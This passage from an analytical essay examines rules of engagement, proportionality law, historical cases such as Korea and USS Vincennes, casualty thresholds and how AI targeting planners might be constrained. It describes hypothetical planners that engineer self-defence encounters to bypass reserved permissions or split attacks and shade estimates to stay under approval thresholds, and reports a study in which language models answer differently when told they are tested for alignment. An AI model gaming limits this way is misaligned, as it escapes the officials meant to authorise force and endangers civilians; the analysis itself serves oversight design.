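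Criminal law adds little restraint. The International Criminal Court can try leaders for the crime of aggression, but only for a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter, and it cannot try nationals of states outside the Rome Statute for that crime. Those states include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran. Even in a state that had joined, a leader who began with a genuine right of self-defence and then went too far would be hard to prosecute. So during a war, a limit on its scale has to come mainly from the government's own orders to its forces.

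## Rules of engagement and what they cost

Rules of engagement are a government's orders to its own forces. They can be stricter than the law but never looser, so a government can use them to forbid a lawful attack it considers too dangerous.

Governments usually keep the rules for real operations secret, but two public texts show how such rules work. The Department of Defense (2023) released the 2005 version of the standing rules for American forces, with many passages blacked out. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists model rules that any country can adapt. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American armed forces.

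### What the rules regulate

The law limits what rules of engagement can permit. Governments add restrictions for political reasons, such as tolerating less civilian harm than the law allows, and commanders add others for practical reasons, such as keeping artillery away from an area where their own patrols are moving. According to Cole and colleagues, the rules do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. An AI planner would therefore receive its goal from one set of orders and its limits from another. Somebody would have to check that the two are consistent, which is why the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, says lawyers should learn how staffs plan and commanders should learn the law.

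The Sanremo menu has rules for many actions that attack proportionality does not cover, including crossing borders, exercising near a potential adversary, shadowing its ships and interfering with satellites. For example, a government could order its bombers to stay 200 kilometres from a border, even though moving a bomber is not an attack.

The American rules include sample orders for an invented crisis in which two US allies, Yellow and Purple, are fighting over their border. The first order tells American forces to stay neutral and at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. After the fighting dies down, a later order tells them to watch the forces of a third country, Orange, which might restart it, and allows them to warn Orange off by any means "short of armed force". It also repeats the 50-mile rule in its numbered list, and only a plain-language remark further down shows that the rule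 no longer applies. A planner that read only the list would wrongly continue to follow the 50-mile rule.

The two texts also differ in what they allow by default. American commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for a higher level of command. Under the Sanremo approach, if the rules do not mention an action, a commander may take it only in self-defence. The American default helps troops act without hesitation, but the Sanremo default seems safer for a machine that searches thousands of plans, because the machine may find one that nobody thought to prohibit. The Sanremo default also slows the force down, since it must ask permission for every useful idea the drafters did not foresee.

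### Hostile acts, hostile intent and self-defence

Under the American rules, a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that it has chosen to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Both definitions include force that would impede the mission. If the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack it without waiting for a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

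When time allows, the troops should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. The troops' response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the defence requires. This applies the purpose measure of self-defence proportionality to one ship or patrol instead of a whole war.

Countries differ on whether a commander may limit a soldier's individual right of self-defence, and on whether rules of engagement are binding commands or guidance. A planner serving a coalition would need to know which soldiers could refuse its plan and which could depart from it.

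An AI planner could also use self-defence to get around its other limits. Suppose it needs permission to attack a coastal missile battery but not to send a destroyer within the battery's range. If the battery's crew then prepares to fire, the destroyer's captain may shoot in self-defence without asking anyone. A planner rewarded for destroying batteries would have a reason to arrange that encounter, even if nobody told it to. Limits on where forces may go are the best protection against this. Under the American rules, for example, US forces should not enter or remain in areas where foreign forces are fighting each other unless the proper authority directs them to.

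### Permissions reserved to higher command

Some decisions stay with people far above the force that would carry them out. Under the American rules, the defence secretary must approve measures numbered 001 to 099. The department blacked out almost all of that list, but other passages give examples. Only the president or the secretary may authorise the defence of foreign forces, and within the department only the secretary may approve operations to intercept shipping. In the Sanremo format, a note under a rule names the commander who retains authority over its use. That commander can release the rule for a single case, or for a set period, area or mission.

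Lower-ranking officers may tighten the rules but not loosen them. American commanders must notify the secretary of defense if they tighten rules the secretary has approved, because too much caution can also defeat the government's purpose.

A reserved permission requires a planner to recognise when an action belongs to a listed category, such as bombing within five miles of a certain border, and to stop and ask before taking it. Unlike an impact penalty, it does not depend on the planner predicting how the enemy will react. The planner would have to ask even if it had wrongly ruled out retaliation, a mistake that could reduce an impact penalty to zero. The weakness is that somebody has to list the right categories beforehand.

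### Limits near the Chinese border in Korea

The Korean War shows both the use and the weakness of such a list. When Washington authorised operations in North Korea in September 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, to keep his aircraft out of Chinese and Soviet territory. They added that, as a matter of policy, only Korean ground troops were to operate in the provinces along those borders. On 24 October MacArthur lifted the restriction on ground troops, which he called a military necessity. The Joint Chiefs questioned the decision but let it stand.

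In early November MacArthur ordered his bombers to destroy the Korean ends of the bridges over the Yalu river, which forms most of the border with China. Hours before take-off, the Joint Chiefs postponed all bombing within five miles of the border. MacArthur protested that more Americans and allies would die with every hour of delay. President Truman then approved the attack, but aircraft still could not bomb the dams and power stations along the river or enter Chinese airspace. MacArthur also wanted to let his pilots chase enemy jets across the river. American diplomats consulted six allied governments, all six objected, and Washington dropped the idea.

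The rules required pilots to approach the bridges along the river, under fire from guns on the Chinese bank that they were not allowed to attack. By the end of November they had cut some of the bridges, but by then the river was freezing and troops could walk across. Heavier bombing might not have changed the campaign, because large Chinese forces had crossed before the argument about the bridges began.

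The rules did not keep China out of the war either. Its troops started crossing into Korea on 19 October, five days before MacArthur lifted the restriction on ground troops. If China's threshold was the 38th parallel, the Americans had set their limit too far north. The rules may still have helped to keep the war inside Korea. Communist aircraft rarely attacked the UN's ports and airfields in the South and never attacked its bases in Japan, and American generals told Congress in 1951 that this restraint was valuable to them. But the Communists may have lacked the means to attack, so nobody can say how much of their restraint was a response to American restraint.

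On 8 October 1950 two American jets mistakenly strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok, and Moscow protested but did not retaliate. In June 1952, with Washington's approval, American aircraft bombed the power stations on the Yalu that Truman had protected, and the war did not spread. Because those attacks had required Washington's permission rather than being permanently banned, the government could reconsider them when the risk seemed lower.

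### Two opposite errors

Rules of engagement that are too restrictive may leave a force unable to protect itself or carry out its mission, while rules that are too loose may lead it to fire when its government does not want it to and start a wider fight. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, analysed both failures in a 1991 article, *Rules of Engagement*.

A little arithmetic shows why correcting one error tends to cause the other. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft will attack a ship, H the harm if the ship holds its fire and the aircraft attacks, and F the harm if the ship shoots down an aircraft that meant no harm. Holding fire has an expected cost of pH, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Firing is therefore the better choice only if

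p > F/(F + H).

If a mistaken shot and a hit on the ship would be equally bad, the captain should fire when an attack is more likely than not. If a mistaken shot could start a war and is nine times as bad as a hit on the ship, the captain should fire only when the probability of an attack is above 0.9. Captains who choose their own threshold may set it too low for their government's purposes, because they are responsible for their crews but not for dealing with the war. A stricter rule corrects for this but lets more attackers shoot first.

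Better information can reduce both errors, but signs of hostile intent are often weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose one approaching aircraft in a thousand is hostile, and a warning sign appears in 90% of attackers and 1% of harmless flights. Only about 8% of the aircraft that show the sign would be attackers. A planner that treated the sign as proof would shoot down about eleven harmless aircraft for every attacker.

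### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. They killed 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. Iraq apologised, and Saddam Hussein said the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker.

The navy's inquiry into the attack on Stark, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed poor leadership and a loss of readiness, not weak rules. The rules had allowed the captain, Glenn Brindel, to warn the aircraft and, if it ignored the warning, to defend the ship without waiting to be hit first. But the crew had left a weapons-control station unmanned, and the gun that served as the last defence against missiles was on standby. Naval History and Heritage Command's *There Are No Benign Operations* groups Stark with two earlier attacks on American ships, in 1807 and 1937,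 in which self-defence also came late or fell short. It attributes the pattern to the navy underestimating its vulnerability in peacetime. Changing the rules would not have corrected this, although Brindel's crew also had a specific reason to relax, because the United States did not regard Iraq as an enemy.

The bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 is a clearer case of rules that were too weak. A suicide bomber drove a truck past sentries whose weapons were not loaded and into the building, killing 241 American service members. A Defense Department commission concluded that the rules of engagement had contributed to a mind-set that made the force less ready for such an attack. It treated the rules as one contributing cause, alongside failures of security and intelligence.

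After the attack on Stark, the navy revised its rules for the Gulf to clarify that captains could act on hostile intent. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. A U.S. Naval Institute account of the debate over the rules, published in May 1989, described frustration, confusion and distrust about them among naval officers since Vietnam.

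Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing at a steady speed and sending a civilian identification code. But the crew had identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending and speeding up. Captain William Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Most of the radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The inquiry attributed the mistake to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. It concluded that Rogers had acted within the rules, given what the crew had told him, and it also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near the fighting.

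The revised rules may have made the mistake easier but did not make it inevitable. David Carlson, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, followed the same aircraft on radar and decided it was not a threat. In *Naval Rules of Engagement*, Hayes (1989) drew on the Gulf operations and found that a commander's perceptions matter as much as the other side's actions. Rogers had also pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, which US officials acknowledged only years later. A firmer limit on the ship's position might have prevented the shootdown without making Rogers wait longer before firing on a real attacker.

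Sagan's distinction is useful for judging rules before anyone applies them, but these cases show how hard it is to tell afterwards which error occurred. The rules allowed Stark to fire, but it did not. They also allowed Vincennes to fire on what its crew wrongly believed was a fighter. The shootdown did not lead to a wider war. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later, and some historians think its leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them.

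Vincennes' combat system had recorded the airliner's altitude correctly, so an AI system that read out the data might have saved the passengers. But automation can also create the error, and rules that allow a force to shoot at anything classified as a threat don't protect against a wrong classification. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the operators fired in self-defence. The British inquiry listed the rules of engagement for such missiles among the contributing causes, along with the software's classification criteria and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment.

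### The case that restrictions cost lives

Some soldiers have good reason to resent restrictive rules. In April 1965 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed anti-aircraft missile sites under construction near Hanoi. Air commanders asked to destroy them before they could fire, but Washington refused, partly because an attack might kill Soviet technicians, which carried a real risk of escalation. On 24 July a missile shot down an American fighter, killing one of its two crew members and leaving the other a prisoner. Washington approved an attack on missile sites only after that.

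The dispute in Afghanistan was mainly about a tactical directive that General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander of the international force, issued in July 2009. He told officers to limit air strikes and similar force against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be hurt. Troops could still use such force in self-defence if they had no other option. Many soldiers complained that in practice they had to let attackers escape or wait too long for support.

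The battle of Ganjgal, on 8 September 2009, became the best-known example. Insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops, who called for artillery and air support and did not get enough in time. Five Americans died, one of them later from his wounds. Captain William Swenson, who received the Medal of Honor for his part in the battle, told investigators that officers at headquarters had second-guessed his requests for fire. Army investigators mainly blamed battalion leaders, calling their actions inadequate and ineffective. Both accounts could be right, since officers who fear punishment for civilian deaths may apply a rule more strictly than its text requires. When General David Petraeus revised the directive in 2010, he barred subordinates from adding restrictions without his approval.

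Critics also noted that American deaths in Afghanistan rose from 155 in 2008 to 499 in 2010. But over the same period the number of American troops grew from about 30,000 to about 100,000, and they moved into areas that the Taliban controlled, so the totals don't show what effect the directive had. According to UN counts, Afghan government and international forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. The fall is consistent with the directive working, though other changes could have contributed.

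### Field evidence on restraint

Researchers have tried to measure whether sparing civilians also weakens an insurgency. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra et al., 2010) used the international force's records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties in Afghanistan over 15 months from January 2009. It compared districts with similar past trends in violence, some of which then had an incident in which international forces harmed civilians. A typical incident, with about two casualties, led to roughly six more violent incidents over the next six weeks in an average district of 83,000 people. Deaths elsewhere had no such effect, which suggests that the cause was local people's desire for revenge rather than insurgent propaganda.

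The comparison depends on matched districts being alike in everything else that affects violence. An army about to launch an offensive, for example, could cause both the civilian deaths and the later fighting. Condra and colleagues found no similar effect in Iraq, but *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), a later study by Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro, did find one there, using data from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them. The reaction varied with local politics. Killings by the coalition did not increase attacks in areas of mixed population, and killings by insurgents did not reduce them in Sunni areas.

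Joseph Felter, a former US Army officer, and Shapiro used this research in 2017 to defend what commanders in Afghanistan called "courageous restraint". In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, they argue that a counterinsurgent force depends on information from civilians, so harming civilians can make later operations more dangerous for its soldiers. The argument is plausible but not independent confirmation, because both had worked on the 2010 study.

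*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, 2018) has the strongest research design, which relies on rounding in an American computer system used during the Vietnam War. The system combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score and rounded it to a letter grade from A to E. Planners saw the letter and used it in deciding where to bomb. Two hamlets with nearly identical scores could therefore receive different grades and different amounts of bombing, almost at random.

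Dell and Querubin found that bombing strengthened the communists. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38%. It also raised the chance of a communist attack on local security forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. They also compared hamlets on either side of a military boundary between the army, which relied on overwhelming firepower, and the marines, who put more effort into winning local support. Insurgents attacked more on the army's side, although the two forces differed in other ways too.

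The Vietnam study measures the effect of bombing, not of a rule of engagement, and its main results apply to hamlets whose scores were close to a rounding point. But its design makes it unlikely that the more heavily bombed hamlets were more dangerous to begin with.

In *Bombing to Lose?*, the American political scientist Jason Lyall examined nearly 23,000 air operations in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011, including both strikes and low passes meant to intimidate. Strikes increased insurgent attacks for at least 90 days, but civilian casualties explained little of the rise. If that finding is right, a rule that made strikes more precise without making them rarer might not have helped much. Lyall's earlier study of Chechnya compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages that it had not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled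 villages relative to the others, the reverse of what Condra and colleagues would predict.

Taken together, the evidence from Afghanistan, Iraq and Vietnam makes it hard to argue that restraint towards civilians generally loses counterinsurgency wars, although Chechnya suggests that cruelty does not always backfire. A particular restriction may still get soldiers on a particular patrol killed. The benefits of restraint may appear weeks later and in another unit's area, so scoring an AI planner on single engagements would leave them out.

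### Why the findings may not carry over to major wars

In a counterinsurgency, civilians can inform on the insurgents or join them, and most of the explanations for these results depend on that choice. Civilians in a war between major powers have much less influence over the next day's fighting. An air strike that kills two people in a town will not bring many recruits to a nearby tank division within six weeks.

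The restrictions that matter most for escalation protect places such as airfields across a border or radars that warn of nuclear attack, which may have great military value and few civilians nearby. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of more than thirty air campaigns, concluded that bombing civilians rarely forces a government to give in, while defeating its military strategy sometimes does. If that is right, a military gives up little by obeying a rule against attacking cities but may give up a great deal by obeying one that protects airfields or supply routes.

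The United States supplied Ukraine with long-range missiles but for a long time did not let it fire them into Russia, mainly to avoid escalation. These were conditions on aid rather than rules of engagement for American troops, but they left the same kind of decision to Washington. Ukrainian leaders argued that the limits led to deaths by protecting the airfields from which Russia bombed their cities. When the Biden administration relaxed the limits in November 2024, Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the city of Dnipro but did not attack NATO. This partly supports the critics, though it does not show that Russia would have reacted the same way in 2022.

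A government can also choose not to escalate after an enemy crosses one of its red lines. CNAS gives two examples from 2024: an Iranian-backed drone strike that killed three American soldiers, and a large Iranian missile and drone attack on Israel. Neither started a full-scale war at the time, although one followed in 2026. Both times, leaders had time to decide how to respond. An AI planner authorised to retaliate by itself could remove that time, and the research on counterinsurgency has not tested what would happen then.

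### American policy and AI-supported targeting since 2025

The US government has moved towards looser rules. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased the limits on air strikes and special-operations raids outside conventional battlefields, which gave commanders more freedom to choose targets without approval from above. In September 2025 Hegseth told a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He argues that such rules constrain soldiers and make them less lethal.

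The campaign against suspected drug traffickers shows how much a limit on force depends on the official who can lift it. Under the 2005 standing rules, American forces supporting operations against drugs abroad could use force only in self-defence "unless otherwise directed" by the defence secretary. Since September 2025, American forces have carried out lethal strikes on boats that the administration says were carrying drugs. It calls this an armed conflict with the cartels, a description many legal scholars dispute. The old rule would not have stopped the strikes, because it left the decision to the defence secretary, who now wanted them.

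Published rules cover AI planners less than they cover weapons. The 2005 standing rules predate today's AI, and nothing in their unredacted text deals with targets that software proposes. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is aimed at weapons that can select and attack targets, so it mostly does not cover systems that only recommend targets to an officer.

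Congress has begun to look at this gap. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reported that senators were taking steps to restrict how the department develops and uses AI, but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and safeguards against civilian harm.

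Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should. A lawful strike might split a coalition or anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. Escalation is part of the policy adviser's question, which no fixed rule can settle. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate AI systems.

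Senior officials cannot easily review targets as fast as an AI system proposes them. If a policy adviser spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1,000 targets that Maven reportedly suggested on the first day of the Iran war, the review would take 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a full day. Officers under that pressure would probably approve whatever the system proposed. A government that wants a senior official to make a real decision therefore has to reserve only a few kinds of target for that official, such as those near a nuclear power's border or connected with its nuclear forces, and let lower commanders handle the rest.

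## How much harm an advantage may justify

A senior official who receives a planner's proposal still has to decide whether the military advantage is worth the expected harm. Impact penalties and attack proportionality both limit how much harm an advantage may justify. An impact penalty sets that limit with a fixed number, the penalty weight, whereas the law on proportionality prohibits "excessive" harm without defining the term numerically.

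A little algebra shows how close the two are. Let A be the military advantage of an attack, H the civilian harm the attacker expects, and p the most harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The attack is proportionate if

H/A ≤ p, which is the same as A − H/p ≥ 0.

The second form is an impact penalty with a weight of 1/p. If one unit of advantage justifies up to two units of harm, p is 2 and the weight is 0.5. Anyone who programs a numerical threshold for "excessive" harm therefore also chooses a penalty weight.

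An impact penalty and the proportionality rule would lead a planner to different plans. A planner with an impact penalty picks the action with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. The proportionality rule only limits how much harm an advantage can justify, and a commander may choose any attack within that limit after taking the required steps to reduce harm. The planner's reward can also include whatever the designer likes, such as a wider choice of later moves, while the law counts only a concrete and direct advantage.

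A constant weight p also sets no upper limit on civilian deaths, because an attack with a hundred times the advantage may kill a hundred times as many civilians. Whether the law sets such a limit is disputed. Under the ICRC's commentary it does, so a planner that followed the commentary would need a cap on H as well as the weight p.

### Quantities without a common unit

Choosing p is hard because advantage and harm have no common unit. A committee faced this problem in 2000 when it advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, the ICTY, on whether to investigate NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia the year before. It found extreme cases easy to judge. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing a field nearby. The committee wrote that most cases are less clear because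 the comparison is "often between unlike quantities and values".

The committee listed four questions that remain open once someone decides to apply the rule. What are the relative values of the military advantage and the civilian harm? What counts toward each total? Over what time and area should the attacker measure them? How much danger must commanders accept for their own forces to spare civilians? A programmer would have to answer all four before a planner could make the calculation.

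Changing only the period and area assessed can change the result. NATO aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, roughly one for every 21 sorties. The committee saw no sign in these totals of a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. But Human Rights Watch had found that almost two-thirds of the deaths occurred in 12 incidents, and those attacks look much worse when assessed individually.

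Judges at the tribunal had raised a related point that January in the *Kupreškić* case, suggesting that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might break the law through their cumulative effect. The committee thought instead that attacks that are each lawful do not become a crime merely by adding up, though a court might compare all the civilian victims with the goals of the whole campaign. An impact penalty applied to every action adds up the harm, but if its weight is fixed, the thousandth death adds no more to the penalty than the first.

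A planner choosing how high aircraft should fly would also need a number for how much extra risk to civilians it may accept for each reduction in the risk to a crew. For part of the campaign, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, a height from which crews might not be able to check a target by eye. The committee found nothing inherently unlawful about flying that high, and thought modern technology had let crews distinguish military targets in the vast majority of cases.

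The committee left the relative values of military advantage and harm to the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". It expected such commanders to agree in many clear cases, but expected those from different military traditions to disagree in close ones. It also thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same values.

### What happened when researchers asked the experts

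An experiment by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), reported in *Unreliable Protection*, largely supported that expectation. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. De Wijze and colleagues then checked whether the experts agreed with one another, whether their answers changed with the facts that ought to matter, and how well they resisted bias.

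Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers responded to the relevant facts, and they understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on how to apply it. In both groups, the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans. The Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than the American officers did.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, explained in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that calculating the permitted number of civilian deaths would mean multiplying the target's military value by a coefficient, and "nobody can actually say what this number should be". This coefficient is p, which the researchers had hoped experts could supply.

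*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on the targeted killing of suspected terrorists, also found that proportionality judgements responded to relevant facts, in this case among 331 lawyers and legal academics. Experts therefore seem to know what should make an attack easier or harder to justify, but don't agree on how much harm a given advantage justifies. A developer could reasonably use their judgements to teach a planner which of two attacks is worse, but using them to set p would be much riskier. If half the experts would accept 5 deaths for a certain target and the other half 45, a planner trained on the average would accept 25, a figure none of them supports.

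A survey may exaggerate the disagreement, because officers at war have legal advisers, classified intelligence and the shared habits of their own service, which might bring their answers closer together. But these influences would produce agreement more readily within one army than between allies, and coalition planners would still have to choose whose habits to follow.

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes that the law should focus on the process before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, questions whether experts can give practical guidance and turns to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character of the person who acts. Cohen's proposal suits an AI planner better, since a developer can make the planner record how it verified each target and which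 less harmful options it considered. But a careful process can still end in an attack that kills too many people, so somebody has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

### Damage estimates and casualty thresholds

Armed forces already use numbers in that comparison. American officers estimate collateral damage in stages. They first look for civilian buildings within range of the weapon's effects. If there are any, they check whether a smaller bomb, another fuse or a different angle would avoid them. They estimate casualties only if a risk remains. To do this, they multiply the affected area by the density of people expected there at that hour, and then by the share of those people the weapon would probably kill or injure.

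Suppose a bomb would affect 600 square metres of an apartment block, which in the evening holds 5 people per 100 square metres, and would kill or injure 40% of them. The estimate is 30 × 0.4, or 12 casualties. At noon, when most residents are at work and there is only 1 person per 100 square metres, the estimate falls to between 2 and 3. The calculation shows how many casualties a delay would prevent. But such estimates often leave out secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored at the target, and later effects, such as a hospital losing power.

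A casualty threshold, which armed forces call a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from higher command. The reported American threshold in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. During the later war against Islamic State, thresholds varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was, and some American thresholds have been as low as zero. The Pentagon had dropped the term and the practice from its doctrine by 2018.

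A threshold determines who must approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. If the threshold is 10 expected civilian deaths, an attack expected to kill three civilians to destroy one parked motorcycle is below it but almost certainly unlawful. An attack expected to kill 12 civilians to stop a missile battery from firing on a city exceeds the threshold but may be lawful. Even a threshold of zero does not forbid attacks that would probably kill a civilian, but only requires a more senior officer to approve them.

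The reported Israeli thresholds in Gaza show what happens if officers forget this distinction. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that a strike killing 20 civilians was allowed, "even without special permission", against anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars the limit had rarely reached 10.

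Israel's military replied to the first of these reports that it assesses the advantage and expected harm of each strike individually, not by category, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It told The New York Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October but that its forces had followed the law. A threshold of 20 is consistent with the military's reply if officers weighed each strike below it. The operator said they did not, and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

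Suppose a plan needs approval only if it is expected to kill more than 20 civilians. If approval takes time and nothing else penalizes civilian deaths, a plan expected to kill 20 can proceed as quickly as one expected to kill nobody. A planner rewarded for speed would then benefit from splitting one large attack into two smaller ones, or from choosing assumptions that bring the estimate down to 20. Commanders could guard against this by having a separate system make the estimate, adding up expected deaths across a whole operation, and checking for suspiciously many estimates just under the limit.

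### Whether to count at all

Dorsey, a legal scholar, thinks this kind of counting does harm even when everyone understands what a threshold is for. A figure that officers see early tends to pull their later judgements towards it, a bias called anchoring, so a limit of 20 can make 15 deaths seem normal. People also tend to trust a computer's recommendations too much, and officers who keep accepting them may lose the skill to judge for themselves. Dorsey also objects on moral grounds that treating civilians as data points makes their deaths easier to accept, and that weighing lives is meant to be difficult because the stakes are so high.

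The best argument for numbers is that experts disagree about how much harm an advantage may justify, so without a stated limit each commander applies their own. Nobody else can see that limit, and the protection civilians receive depends on who is on duty. A written estimate lets investigators compare expected deaths with actual deaths and correct the method if its estimates are repeatedly too low. It also lets political leaders see that 200 strikes with 5 expected deaths each will probably kill 1,000 people, which they could not see from any single decision. Anchoring can also work in civilians' favour, since a very low threshold can lead officers to treat any death as needing a special reason.

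Dorsey's warnings are a strong case against letting a number replace the weighing of harm and advantage, but a weaker one against making estimates. Dorsey also argues that AI systems cannot handle ambiguity or incomplete intelligence because they process data deterministically, but this is out of date. Statistical models can give a range instead of a single figure, and current language models can discuss several readings of an ambiguous report. Speed is still a danger, because an officer with only seconds to decide will probably look at the figure and not the range.

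### An attempt to program the rule

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers show what it would take to program all the legal tests of targeting. Their hypothetical system follows the targeting cycle that American and NATO staffs use, from setting goals to assessing the result. They make no claim about how to build its parts.

In an invented example, a planner has to delay an armoured brigade by attacking its fuel. It scores advantage and harm in points, and its designers have set p at 0.3.

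1. **Goal.** The commander's goal determines what counts as an advantage. Here it is delay.
2. **Target.** The planner verifies that each target is military and compares those with similar advantages. A depot in a town offers 10 points of advantage and 6 of harm. A group of fuel trucks in a field offers 10 and 2, so the planner chooses the trucks.
3. **Weapon.** The planner divides harm by advantage. With a large bomb the ratio is 2/10, or 0.2, which is below 0.3 and therefore legal. A smaller bomb would give 8 points of advantage and 0.8 of harm, a ratio of 0.1. The planner selects the smaller bomb because its ratio is lower. It also rejects any weapon that is illegal in itself.
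4. **Final checks.** The planner repeats the tests until the moment of release. If a bus full of refugees stops beside the trucks and the expected harm rises to 4, the ratio becomes 0.5 and the planner cancels the attack.
5. **Assessment.** The planner records the actual effects and uses them in the next round.

Kwik and colleagues show that a program can apply the rule once it has the inputs, but the disagreement is about the inputs. They take the threshold p as given, though how much harm it permits depends on how the planner scores advantage. If the planner doubled all its advantage scores, the same p would permit twice as much harm. Whoever scores the advantage therefore controls how much harm is permitted, and in an automated system that could be the planner itself.

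The formula for reducing harm can also encourage escalation, because it selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, not the one with the least harm. Suppose a small raid would close a runway for one day and kill one civilian, while a heavy raid would close it for ten days and kill five. The heavy raid has half the ratio, so the planner would choose it, even if the operation needed the runway closed for only a day. Kwik and colleagues use the ratio because the law lets commanders reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much advantage. But a planner that minimises the ratio will tend to prefer larger attacks whenever advantage grows faster than civilian harm.

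The formula for choosing between targets has a simpler mistake. It selects the first target if the two advantages are similar and the first is less dangerous to civilians, and "else" it selects the second. If the advantages differ, the planner therefore has to attack whichever target comes second, although the law leaves the choice open in that case.

Finally, Kwik and colleagues let the system skip the proportionality and harm-reduction tests wherever no civilians are present. This is legally sound and would save computing time in the desert or under the sea. But a planner hunting missile submarines would then run no test that compares the advantage with any kind of harm.

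### The prices that language models apply

A language model's answers imply a weight on harm even when no p is programmed. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) estimated this weight in September for 20 models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model played a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy, and rated its willingness from 0 to 100.

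The prompt described the war's chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as either low or high. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated everything with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The models gave 12,800 answers in total.

The extra sentence reduced the average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for every model. It also changed which features mattered most. The table shows the effect of moving each feature from low to high, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a model's answers normally vary. Success and support made the models more willing, and the other three features made them less willing.

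| Feature | Ordinary prompt | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

With the ordinary prompt, high civilian losses cancelled about 70% of the appeal of a high chance of success, but with the extra sentence they outweighed it. Success was the most important feature for 17 of the 20 models with the ordinary prompt and remained so for only eight once the sentence was added. Civilian victims mattered most to the choices of the other 12.

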